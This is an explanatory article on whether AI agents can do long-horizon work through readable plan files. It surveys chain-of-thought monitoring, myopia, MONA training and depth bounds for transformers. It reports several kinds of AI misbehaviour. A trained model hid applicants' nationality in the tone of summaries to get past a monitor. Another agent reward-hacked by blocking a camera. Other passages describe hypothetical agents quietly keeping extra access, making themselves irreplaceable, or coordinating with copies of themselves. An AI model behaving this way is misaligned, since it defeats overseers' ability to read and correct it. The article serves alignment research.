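# Written plans in place of hidden planning: can AI agents do long-horizon work one readable step at a time?

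## What it means to put an agent's plan in writing

Externalized planning means building AI agents whose long-range plans are kept in ordinary text outside the model. An agent here is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, together with software that lets it act, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages. The model reads the current plan, chooses and carries out the next small step, records what happened in a file and stops. A later run of the same model continues from that file. This is useful in engineering because a job of several weeks does not fit into one run. It also interests researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. If an agent has to write down the long-range part of its reasoning, people can read that part before the agent acts on it.

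### What passes from one step to the next

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the results of the layer below. One such run is called a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the text and runs the model again. The numbers the layers compute are called activations, and people cannot read them directly. A model is doing latent planning when it works out later steps in its activations without writing them down.

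Each forward pass produces a new token, and the next pass receives that token along with all the text before it. Most systems also cache some activations from earlier tokens so that the next pass doesn't have to recompute them. The text fully determines what is in the cache, so a model given the same text afresh would compute the same activations. Still, the cache allows an intermediate result to remain in the activations for a while without appearing in the text.

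A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts, and then reads back as input. It lasts for one call, which is a single request to the model with its own input and output, and which may contain thousands of forward passes. The context window limits how much text a call can hold. When the call ends, its activations no longer matter. The weights, which are the numbers set in training that hold the model's general knowledge, don't change, so the next call has the same skills but no record of the job.

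A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model, runs the tools and stores text between calls. It has to supply all the information about the job that the model will have in the next call. *Chain-of-Thought Alignment*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of AutoGPT, an early scaffold around the model GPT-4. Such programs feed parts of a growing natural-language record back into the model, with prompts to plan subtasks, criticise its own work and summarise memories. A plan file is a text stored in that record that lists goals, steps and progress.

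| | Next forward pass, same call | Next call |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | In part, through the cache | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes, as text | Only if the scaffold stores it and passes it on |
| Plan file | Yes, once it is in the input | Yes |
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |

### An example: replacing a firm's billing software

Suppose a firm asks an agent to replace its billing software within twelve weeks. In week 1 a first call reads the request, works through it in a chain of thought and writes a plan file. By week 4 the file looks like this:

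```
GOAL   All billing runs on the new system by the end of week 12.
RULES  No customer gets the same invoice twice.
       Ask the finance manager before any change to live records.
STEPS  1  List what staff use the old system for     done, week 1
       2  Match old customer fields to new ones      done, week 2
       3  Load a test copy of the records            done, week 3
       4  Compare March invoices, old against new    under way
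       5  Fix the differences
       6  Run both systems side by side, weeks 7 to 10
       7  Switch over, week 11
       8  Shut down the old system, week 12
NEXT   Step 4, customers A to F
```

The scaffold starts a call. The input consists of a standing instruction (read the plan, do the next item, update the plan, stop), the file above and a list of tools. The model writes a short chain of thought: the old system's March invoices are in a folder, the new system can produce the same month from the test records, and a script could compare the two line by line. It writes the script and runs it. Of 612 invoices, 9 differ. The model opens the nine and finds that each of those customers has a discount that began in the middle of March. It then changes these lines of the file:

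```
STEPS  4  Compare March invoices, old against new    A to F done
       5  Fix the differences
          - discounts that start mid-month (9 of 612, A to F):
            old system counts from the start date,
            new system applies them to the whole month
NEXT   Step 4, customers G to M
```

The scaffold saves the file and the call ends. The next call gets the standing instruction, the tools and the new version of the file, and nothing else. It has no memory of the script or of the nine invoices beyond the lines above. If the earlier call noticed that the March export leaves out credit notes, and did not write that down, the new call has to discover it again or go wrong. (Many real scaffolds also pass on a summary or the last stretch of the transcript. The bare version makes the dependence on the file easier to see.)

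A written plan preserves mistakes as well as findings. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, says that written workspaces keep earlier results available for later steps but do not check whether the move from one state to the next was valid. If the call had marked A to F as done after comparing only A to D, the next call would still start at G.

The model can compare the invoices for A to F without considering week 11. The reason for running both systems side by side before the switch is in the order of the steps, which the first call worked out and the finance manager can read on any day of the project. Suppose instead that in week 4 the model stores the discount rules in a form that only the agent can maintain, so that the firm will be unable to do without the agent after week 12. A human consultant could form that intention without writing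 it down. The alignment case for plan files depends on the model being unable to do the same, or at least unable to do it well.

### Two kinds of short sight

Alignment researchers use the word "myopia" for two kinds of short-sightedness that they would like an AI system to have. Myopic cognition is reasoning that does not model events beyond a short horizon, whatever the system wants. A system with myopic preferences cares only about near-term outcomes, however far ahead it can reason. A forecaster who will be paid this afternoon for a prediction about 2050 may care about nothing past this afternoon, but still has to think decades ahead. A clerk who wants the firm to last a century but only ever thinks about the form on the desk has myopic cognition without myopic preferences. Externalized planning aims for myopic cognition in each call, and critics dispute whether a chain of such calls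 is short-sighted as a whole.

*Open Problems with Myopia* makes a different distinction, between myopic cognition and myopic training, which rewards only near-term results. The essay says that such training may not produce a myopic system, and that nobody had yet defined myopic cognition precisely. Its main example is an agent whose preferences give no weight to later time steps. Pressing a button gives this agent +1 reward in the present episode and −10 in the next, so the agent presses it. An agent that held back would be giving up reward now for more reward later. Deception during training involves the same trade, because a system with aims of its own behaves well under supervision so that it can pursue those aims once the supervision ends. The hope was that an agent indifferent to later time steps would have no motive to deceive, but most of the essay is about ways this hope might fail.

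Much of the work that people want from AI systems is long, so developers can't simply confine them to short jobs. Ought, a research organisation that was building tools for scientific literature review, made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which contrasted two ways to build a system. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise everything end to end and supervise only the final result. In a process-based system, they break the task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Data on the outcomes of government policy or forecasts over several decades are expensive or do not exist, so developers have little to train on. Where the data do exist, a capable system may learn to game the measure.

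Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) named the central technical problem as reducing long-horizon tasks to short-horizon tasks that each make sense on their own, which is called factored cognition. Breaking a task down is itself a task, so the system can do that too as it works. Ought expected this to improve safety partly by limiting how much computation happens out of sight and how much unreadable intermediate state the parts pass around. In Ought's view, a model is most likely to fail by pursuing hidden aims where it can keep extensive knowledge from people, "akin to developing new branches of science that we can't follow". Limiting hidden computation and state leaves less room for such knowledge in the model's activations.

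### How the idea took shape

The technique came before the safety argument. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that language models of the time could write a simple program and yet fail to predict its output. They attributed this to the fixed number of layers in a single forward pass, which keeps the model from using more computation on a harder problem. Without changing the architecture, they trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and finally 86. Later passes can read the carried 1 from the text, so the model no longer has to hold all of its intermediate state in activations.

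The models trained on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, those without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily as they got larger. The scratchpad also raised accuracy on evaluating polynomials, from 8.8% to 20.1% when the model saw only a few examples in its input, and from 31.8% to 50.7% after further training on the task. But with only 374 human-written Python problems to learn from, models that used the scratchpad to trace a program line by line got 5% of outputs right, against 10% for models that predicted the output directly.

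A month or so later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models could do this without special training if the input included a few worked examples. One model was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It gave 27 when it answered immediately, but after seeing examples with the reasoning written out, it wrote the two steps and gave 9. On GSM8K, a test set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It did not help models much smaller than 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

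Wei and colleagues also tested two variants to find out why writing out the reasoning helped. In one, the model replaced the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. In the other, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Both did about as well as no reasoning, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered, as did writing them before the answer. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

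Tamera Lanham, then in a training programme for alignment researchers, turned the technique into a safety proposal. Her post on externalized reasoning oversight, from 3 August 2022, is the earliest that *Chain-of-Thought Alignment* lists. She proposed making a language model think out loud and overseeing that reasoning, so that people can object to how the model reached a decision as well as to the decision itself. She set three conditions for this approach.

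The first condition is a set of tests for whether the reasoning is authentic, which Lanham loosely defined as whatever it takes to trust that reasoning people would object to could not go unnoticed. Researchers can edit a step in the chain of thought, for example, and see whether the answer changes. She conceded that her own tests were far from foolproof. The second condition is a model that passes such tests. Lanham suggested giving models fewer layers, so that they depend more on the text, or training a model against an adversary that tries to extract the answer from its internal states while it is still reasoning. The third is oversight by automated tools that scan the reasoning for deception, power-seeking or long-range scheming, and block the action before it happens. Developers could also train the model to reason acceptably, but Lanham warned that this might teach it to disguise its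 reasoning, even to hide messages in innocent-looking text.

Ought replied that this was close to its own bet, and said its goal was to build reasoners that are "authentic" and "competitive". Ought defines reasoning as authentic if it is legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusions. A reasoner is competitive if its results are at least as good as those of end-to-end systems. Lanham had asked for competitiveness too, since a safe design that performs badly would not replace an unsafe one. Her proposal left open whether developers might optimise the reasoning process end to end in training, but Ought ruled that out. It wanted to secure authenticity by splitting the work into steps that do not share the larger context, so that a step can use only what another step has explicitly passed to it. The billing agent partly follows this design. Its calls share no memory except the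 file, but each one is given the whole plan, whereas a strict version of Ought's design would give a call the invoices for A to F and very little else.

Both lines of work continued under other names. Ought's approach has also been called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", since January 2025, according to the essay *Thoughts on process based supervision*. Lanham's came to be usually called chain-of-thought monitoring. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group with members at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended that developers invest in this monitoring alongside other safety methods. They acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour.

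### The argument in five premises

Together, these proposals form an argument that AI agents can do useful long-horizon work without hidden reasoning about the far future. The conclusion depends on all five of the argument's premises.

1. Calls that each settle a local step can together carry out a long task. This is Ought's factored cognition, and in the billing example it means that some number of steps like "compare customers A to F" add up to a working system in week 12.

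2. The model cannot do the far-reaching part of the planning inside its activations, so it writes that part down. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives a theoretical reason and an empirical one. The transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot carry out sufficiently complicated computations without putting some of the work into text. Agents also tend to write out their plans in practice, and often fail to keep something out of the chain of thought even on instruction.

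3. The text drives the action, and people can read it. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a follow-up to Lanham's proposal from July 2023, states the dependence openly: such oversight relies on faithful reasoning, that is, on written reasoning that reflects the computation behind the action. With premise 2 this gives the hope that Viswanathan and colleagues describe, that a model would have to reason about its plans in the chain of thought in order to scheme effectively, and so would give people a chance to catch it.

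4. Agents built this way are competitive. If an agent without a readable plan could replace the billing software in three weeks at a tenth of the cost, few firms would wait twelve.

5. Training and redesign leave all of this intact. Ought expected strong pressure the other way, because developers can almost always raise a score by optimising the whole system end to end, and the parts then lose the separate meanings that made them readable. New designs could do the same by letting a model carry its reasoning forward in activations, which researchers call "neuralese"; *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes work on designs that push more reasoning into text, so that neuralese does not become the norm. Lanham, who had joined Anthropic by the end of 2022, had by then grown more worried that some advance in capabilities would make her approach useless.

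## Whether a chain of short-sighted calls is short-sighted as a whole

Suppose an office's clerks lose their memory every evening. Each morning a clerk reads a notebook, does the next job in it, and writes down what happened. After twelve weeks the office has replaced a firm's billing software. Although no clerk remembered more than a day of the work, the office worked toward a date twelve weeks away, ordered its jobs to meet it, and changed the order when something went wrong.

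An agent made of separate calls works the same way, so it is not short-sighted as a whole. It could not do the job if it took no account of week 12. The safety claim is only that the long-range part of the work is in the notebook, where people can read it, and that the clerks bring no long-range plans of their own.

### Where the far future is represented

A system can be short-sighted at one level but not at another. A forward pass is short-sighted if its activations contain no information about events beyond the next small step. A call is short-sighted if nothing in its input or reasoning concerns what happens after its own step. Stored text is short-sighted if it describes only the present step, and a whole system is short-sighted if its actions over the full run are not directed at any distant goal. For example, a model can work out a plan for week 12 one sentence at a time in its chain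 of thought, while each forward pass determines only the next word. A system can also work toward a goal for week 12 even though almost every call deals with a single batch of invoices.

Externalized planning strictly requires short-sightedness only in the activations, which people cannot read. Planning in the text, within individual calls and across the whole system may extend as far ahead as the job requires. Limiting how far ahead each call plans is an extra precaution, and designs differ in how much they limit it.

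The simplest design does the whole job in one long chain of thought. When the model compares the March invoices, its input contains everything it has written since the start, including its thoughts about week 12. The cache also lasts for the whole job.

In a planner-executor setup, one call writes the plan file, and later calls, each starting with a fresh context, carry out one step each.

In factored cognition, the worker that compares the invoices is not told that the firm is about to switch systems. A top-level worker is asked how to replace the software in twelve weeks, but it splits the question into parts and gets back short answers. Much of the plan is therefore in how the parts fit together.

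| | Long chain of thought | Planner and executors | Factored cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to a forward pass | All the reasoning so far | The plan file, or part of it | One subproblem |
| Reach of a call | The whole job | The whole job for the planner, one step for an executor | The whole question for the top worker only |
| Where people can read the plan | One continuous record | The plan file | Many small questions and answers |
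| Reach of the system | The whole job | The whole job | The whole job |

Human institutions already make such divisions. *Decomposing agency* splits agency into goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the capacity to act, and points out that a company can buy its planning from management consultants. But this division can hide a plan's purpose from whoever carries it out. Suppose an executor is told to "copy the customer table to this address, delete the log, stop", with no explanation. It can't tell whether this is a routine migration or a theft. Its cognition is fully myopic, so it would serve whoever wrote the plan, even in a theft that a clerk who knew the purpose might refuse to carry out.

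Hiding the purpose from the executor gives it less to scheme about, but it also removes a check on the planner, so the people who review the plan must do more of the checking. Factored cognition makes their work harder, because a harmful aim may not be visible in any single small question.

### The call that writes the plan

One of the calls has to write the twelve-week plan, and to do that the model must judge distant consequences, such as whether a switch in week 11 is safer than one in week 9. If this takes a far-sighted model, the system contains the ability that the design was supposed to do without. The executors usually run on the same model, so they have the ability too.

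Defenders of written planning can reply that the judgement can be spread over many written steps. The planner might write that invoices go out once a month, that a fair comparison of the two systems therefore needs a full month, that the fixes will take until about week 6, and that both systems should run side by side from week 7 to week 10. Each sentence takes one small inference from the sentences before it, so no single forward pass has to do all the reasoning, even though the conclusion concerns events two months away.

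Alignment researchers had a version of this dispute in 2021. evhub (2021) suggested in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* that a myopic model could simulate a far-sighted process that people have good reason to think safe. The example was HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Critics answered that a long-horizon problem needs foresight somewhere, and that if HCH provides that foresight, HCH becomes the dangerous part or, more probably, the part that is not capable enough.

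Externalized planning is meant to move the foresight, as long as it moves to a place that people can read. The worry about capability is harder to answer, because a plan built from small written inferences may be worse than the plan of a model that grasps the whole situation at once.

The reply is also incomplete, because written steps record the model's inferences but don't explain why it raised these considerations and no others. When the model writes "week 11 looks safest", it may have compared the weeks in its activations, much as an experienced project manager sees at a glance that a schedule won't hold. If a single forward pass can weigh consequences that are months away, the text records the conclusion but not the reasoning. The reply therefore works only to the extent that a forward pass is too weak to do this, which is a question for theory and experiment.

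### The call that reads the plan

An executor that reads the plan file has "switch over, week 11" in its input, and its activations will represent that in some form. If myopic cognition is interpreted strictly, reading the file is enough to make the executor non-myopic.

It's best to concede this and reject the strict reading as too demanding. Oversight depends on whether people can see the long-range considerations the model uses. The executor took "week 11" from a line that the finance manager can also read.

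However, a model can infer things that its input doesn't state. For example, a capable model reading the billing plan could notice that the old system will be gone in week 12, and that whoever maintains the discount rules will then be hard to replace. An inference this short might fit into a forward pass. Turning it into a scheme would take much more reasoning, because the model would have to decide which rules to obscure, how to keep the finance manager from noticing, and what to leave for later. Later calls, which start with only the file, would also have to continue the scheme. They would need either a message in the text or some way to arrive at the same scheme independently.

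The second possibility is less strange than it sounds, because all the calls run the same model. *Open Problems with Myopia* works through such a case with a button that gives +1 to the agent that presses it and −10 to the next agent. Suppose each agent knows its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If all of them press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none of them press, each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's choice therefore does 9 points better by not pressing. This reasoning is called superrationality, and it can lead a series of agents that care nothing for the future to behave as if they did.

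An agent's uncertainty about which step it is at can have the same effect. Suppose the button is changed so that pressing it takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know its step, and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, expects to lose more than it gains by pressing. This is especially relevant to fresh contexts, because a call without memory can only use its input to work out where it is in the job, or whether the job is real or a test.

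Both arguments are strong reasons not to rely on myopic preferences. They are weaker objections to externalized planning, because reasoning about one's copies is elaborate and far-reaching, and a model that had to write it down would expose it. The essay suggests designing agents with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, so that they always press the button and never bargain with their copies. One commenter thought current training methods already push reward-seeking agents in that direction, given the right training environments, but doubted that the agents would stay that way, since long-term values seem likely to dominate once an agent reasons for long enough.

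### The case for agents with readable beliefs

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case that this kind of agent is safer. They define a language agent as a language model inside a program that stores sentences in files and uses them as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident has a written backstory and a growing record of observations. The program feeds the important memories to the model, which writes a plan for the next day and revises it as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day talking to the neighbours. By evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

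Their argument requires only that the stored sentences function as beliefs and desires do in people, whether or not Sam really has any, so that someone who reads the files can tell what the agent is after. Developers can then state a goal in English instead of encoding it in a formula, and can spot a plan to gain power before the agent carries it out.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate the benefit by adjusting figures from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Assuming someone builds artificial general intelligence, Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones. He then gives a 65% chance that some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power, a 40% chance that they disempower humanity for good, and a 95% chance that this is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that language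 agents help "very substantially", so they cut the first and third figures tenfold and halve the second, which lowers the total to 0.05%. A more cautious version halves the first and third and cuts the second by a quarter, which gives 1.9%. They chose the size of these cuts by judgement and did not measure any of them.

They consider the worry that the model inside the agent might develop aims of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, or how the agent is built, and that its weights don't change while the agent runs. To pursue a long-term plan, they argue, the model would have to store information in the agent's memory, and "information stored in this way would not be secret".

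Part of this reply is now out of date, because the model in the billing example can learn from its standing instruction and list of tools that it is running an agent, and roughly how that agent works. The point about the weights still holds, and it is the shortest form of the argument for plan files. But that argument has two gaps, because a long-range aim may need no storage at all, and readable text can still contain secret information.

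A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper compared language agents with a scheme Paul Christiano had worked on earlier, which also builds a strong system out of many calls to a weaker one. Christiano worried about attacks that use inputs to make the underlying model misbehave, and the defences he proposed were expensive. The commenter saw no similar discussion for language agents, questioned whether they would be competitive, and asked what would happen after they had succeeded. The paper does propose one defence, in which a weaker, trusted model would grade each plan for danger and block any that failed. Because this checks only what the plan states, it helps much less if a hostile web page misleads an executor during a harmless step.

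Another critic, Yum, argued that agents that are easy to align are also easy for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini agreed with many of Yum's concerns but pointed out that the paper's claim was about catastrophes in which humans lose control of a system.

### Aims that sit in habits

A person can serve a distant goal without thinking about it. Someone brought up to save money can end up comfortable in old age without ever having thought about retirement while shopping. A trained model might similarly have habits that increase its long-range influence, such as keeping its options open, leaving itself slightly more access than a task needs, or preferring solutions that only it can maintain. These habits would not require lookahead in the activations, and they need not appear in the plan file.

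Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe simple cases of how such habits arise. In one experiment, an agent trained in a grid world full of monsters learned to pick up shields for protection, and it went on collecting them in a world with no monsters. Another agent, trained with many chests and few keys, collected keys as well as opening chests when keys were plentiful. Training had rewarded the means along with the end, so the agents came to pursue the means for its own sake. A model could come to pursue access or influence in the same way if it is useful across many training tasks.

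They think language agents largely escape this, because one can tell such an agent in plain words that keys are only useful for opening chests. This takes care of the goals the agent reads, but does less about dispositions in the weights of the model that reads them.

*Open Problems with Myopia* gives the logical basis for the objection, which is that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. For example, an agent can pursue "do not press the button" as a purely myopic goal. Knowing that an agent is myopic therefore never fully guarantees that it is safe. The essay considered such cases unlikely in practice because the goals involved are more complicated than the ones training would produce. This is only partly reassuring here, since a general preference for keeping options open is not complicated.

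One reply is that habits adapt badly. If the finance manager decides to move the discount rules into a spreadsheet that anyone can edit, an agent that tends to keep control of the rules would have to plan a way around this, and the planning might show in the text. But plenty of harm needs no adaptation. An agent that keeps a little extra access in each of two hundred calls ends up with a lot of it, and a reader of the plan file would find nothing to object to. People would have to notice the pattern in the agent's actions.

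So the original claim holds only in part. Readable plans protect against schemes that an agent has to work out for the case at hand, but not against dispositions it already has from training. To guard against those, developers have to examine the training.

### What short-sighted training does

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) explains why learning often produces short-sighted behaviour even when no one intends it. Suppose a network is learning to predict answers to a series of questions, and it could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer now. When it does well on the later question, training strengthens the parts of the network that produced the later answer. The parts that produced the earlier, worse answer get no special credit for this success and have already been penalised, so other parts gradually replace them. By contrast, reinforcement learning (RL),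 which lets a model act and strengthens whatever leads to high scores, explicitly credits earlier actions with later success, so the system can learn to coordinate its actions over time.

Demski adds that a network containing something like a planner could give short-sighted answers throughout training and still have longer-term aims. Training acts on behaviour, and different kinds of thinking can produce the same behaviour.

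Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned short-sighted training into a method. Its target is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its developers would not want, and specifically hacks that take several steps. In ordinary RL, training pushes the agent at step *i* toward the action that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards from all later steps:

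$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + \dots + r_T\,]$$

(Developers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA cuts off everything after the first term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

Here *r^I* is the immediate reward for the step, and *r^A* is approval, a score for how useful the step seems for the rest of the job. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores each step without looking at what it led to. Training then adjusts the agent as if the episode had ended at that step. In the billing example, ordinary RL would let a smooth switch in week 11 reinforce whatever the model wrote in week 4. Under MONA, the week-4 entry gets only the finance manager's opinion of it in week 4. The agent can still learn to do things that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they should.

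The experiment closest to written planning involves loan applications. A model from Google's Gemini family summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone, so the summary works like a file passed between calls. Another copy of the model reads each summary and penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in 100%. The correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

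Agents trained with ordinary RL scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed under 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. Given the same income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, they praised a Welsh teacher's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that an English teacher had "very little disposable income". When the experimenters switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents, which had the same rewards and monitor, reached about 0.4 and did not react to the switch.

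This is a direct counterexample to the idea that readable text cannot hide information, although the secret was a single fact rather than a plan. It also shows how a chain of calls can be more far-sighted than its parts. Nothing suggests that the model thought about how to influence the decision while writing a summary. Training rewarded the summaries for the decision that came later, and the model developed a habit in their tone. Early on, this worked because any copy of the model would react to a gloomy summary in the same way. Later the agent learned a better code that a copy without this training read less well.

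Something other than the monitor apparently led the agent to conceal nationality. In one run the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still left it out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant, the overseer let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting score as approval. The hidden signal came back, because the agent learned to sway the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to rest on whether a step seems good, not on how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer who approves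 its current step. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that proposes to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. The overseer can't judge what the novel will do without reading it, and may be won over by reading it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, tests how much MONA depends on good approval. It uses another of the original experiments, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In the released data, the reward hacking rate was 91.5% under ordinary RL and zero under MONA with perfect approval, where the agent did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned approximation. The best run again had no hacking, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Those runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million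 in the original, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training. The short training also gave the agent little chance to learn to hack.

These experiments measure what agents do, not how they think. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent may be able to understand and reason about strategies it has no incentive to use. They also warn that a model with a "character" from other training may pursue reward hacks that MONA training never encouraged. A MONA agent can therefore still think about the long term. Conversely, ordinary RL on the final outcome can train a chain of calls to work together toward a distant result, even if each call does only one small step.

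The two methods fit together fairly well, because a plan file gives the overseer something to approve before the results are known. The combination fails if a developer scores the billing agent only on whether the new system works in week 12. That score rewards every entry in the file for its effect on later calls, whether or not the finance manager can tell what that effect is.

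## Why long step-by-step reasoning must pass through text in a standard transformer

The plan file in the billing example is a safeguard only if the model can't work out an equally far-reaching plan in its activations. Whether it can do so depends on how much reasoning fits into one forward pass. A transformer's architecture limits that amount, whatever the model has learned.

### Up through the layers, forward along the text

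Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and each layer computes 1,152 numbers for each token in the text. Layer 10 uses the numbers that layer 9 produced for the same token and, through an operation called attention, for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move forward over any number of tokens, but each such move also takes it up one layer, and it never moves back down.

Suppose that by layer 20, at the word "invoices", the model has worked out that the old billing system counts discounts from their start date. Only layers 21 to 26 can use this result, at that word or any later one. If the next inference takes ten layers, the six remaining layers are too few. The model has to emit tokens that state the result, because an emitted token enters the next forward pass at layer 1. The cache doesn't remove this limit, since it keeps each layer's results only for the layer above.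 It gives the model more results to combine but doesn't let it make a longer chain of inferences.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compared the chain of thought to working memory, the store in which a person keeps intermediate results while thinking. They argued that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer "must use chain of thought as a form of working memory", and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They called this the "externalized reasoning property". The transformer's architecture makes the writing necessary, and people can understand it because a model trained on human text tends to use words much as people do.

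Korbak and colleagues did not claim that this guarantees successful monitoring. A model could give its tokens meanings that nobody can decode, or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. And as models get better at reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will be hard enough to require written reasoning.

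They also distinguished the necessity of thinking out loud from a mere propensity for it. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, but it is unclear how often writing such things was necessary. A propensity can disappear, for example if a model learns that someone monitors its reasoning, or if training penalises long chains of thought. Necessity is more dependable, but it applies only to "sufficiently difficult" tasks, so relying on it requires a way to measure difficulty.

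### Counting steps that nobody can read

Layers are a poor unit for such a measure because it isn't clear whether an operation that only rescales numbers should count as a layer, or whether attention should count the same as a simple multiplication by weights. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses a unit from the theory of computation.

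They treat a network as a circuit of gates joined by wires, with one number on each wire. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A thousand multiplications add 1,000 to the depth if each needs the result of the one before, but only 1 if they all run side by side. Depth is therefore the time the calculation would take if every gate had its own processor.

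Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is the smallest that any suitable circuit achieves:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here *C* ranges over the circuits that compute the network's function *f*, and *P* over the paths through a circuit. The size of *C* may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights. Without that limit, a circuit could store the answer to every possible input in a huge table, so networks that do long serial calculations could count as shallow. Finding the smallest depth is probably intractable for a real network, but any circuit that computes *f* within the size limit gives an upper bound.

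Brown-Cohen and colleagues then mark some points in the calculation as readable. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. They count every token in an ordinary language model as readable, so no unreadable path is longer than one forward pass.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

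| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights (1), add four numbers (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply by weights (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. If people could read the four numbers that leave the second hidden layer, the longest unreadable path would run from the input to that layer's output. The opaque serial depth would fall from 9 to 6, although the network would do the same computation.

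### The bounds for Gemma 3 and for other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted Gemma 3 1B in the same way. In 22 of its 26 layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ *T* each, where *T* is the number of tokens. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add 48. The total is

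$$22\cdot169+4\,(151+2\log_2 T)+48=4370+8\log_2 T$$

At the model's full length of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490. For the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, or 11,662 at that model's full length.

The logarithm comes from attention, which adds up contributions from *T* tokens in pairs, so doubling the text adds just 8 steps in the 1B model. Even a full context window contributes only 120 of the 4,490 steps. A longer input therefore adds few steps to a forward pass, but each new token the model writes starts another pass. Over a 1,000-token chain of thought, the bound on the whole calculation grows to about 4.5 million steps, while the bound on each unreadable stretch stays at 4,490.

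For other designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how the depth grows with the number of layers *L*, tokens *T* and activations per token *D*. O(...) means that the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth | What an unreadable path can do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) | Go up through the layers once |
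| Recurrent blocks instead of attention | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) | Also move along the text without going up |
| Unreadable continuous thoughts, *K* of them | O(*LK*(log *T* + log *D*)) | Return to layer 1 after each thought |
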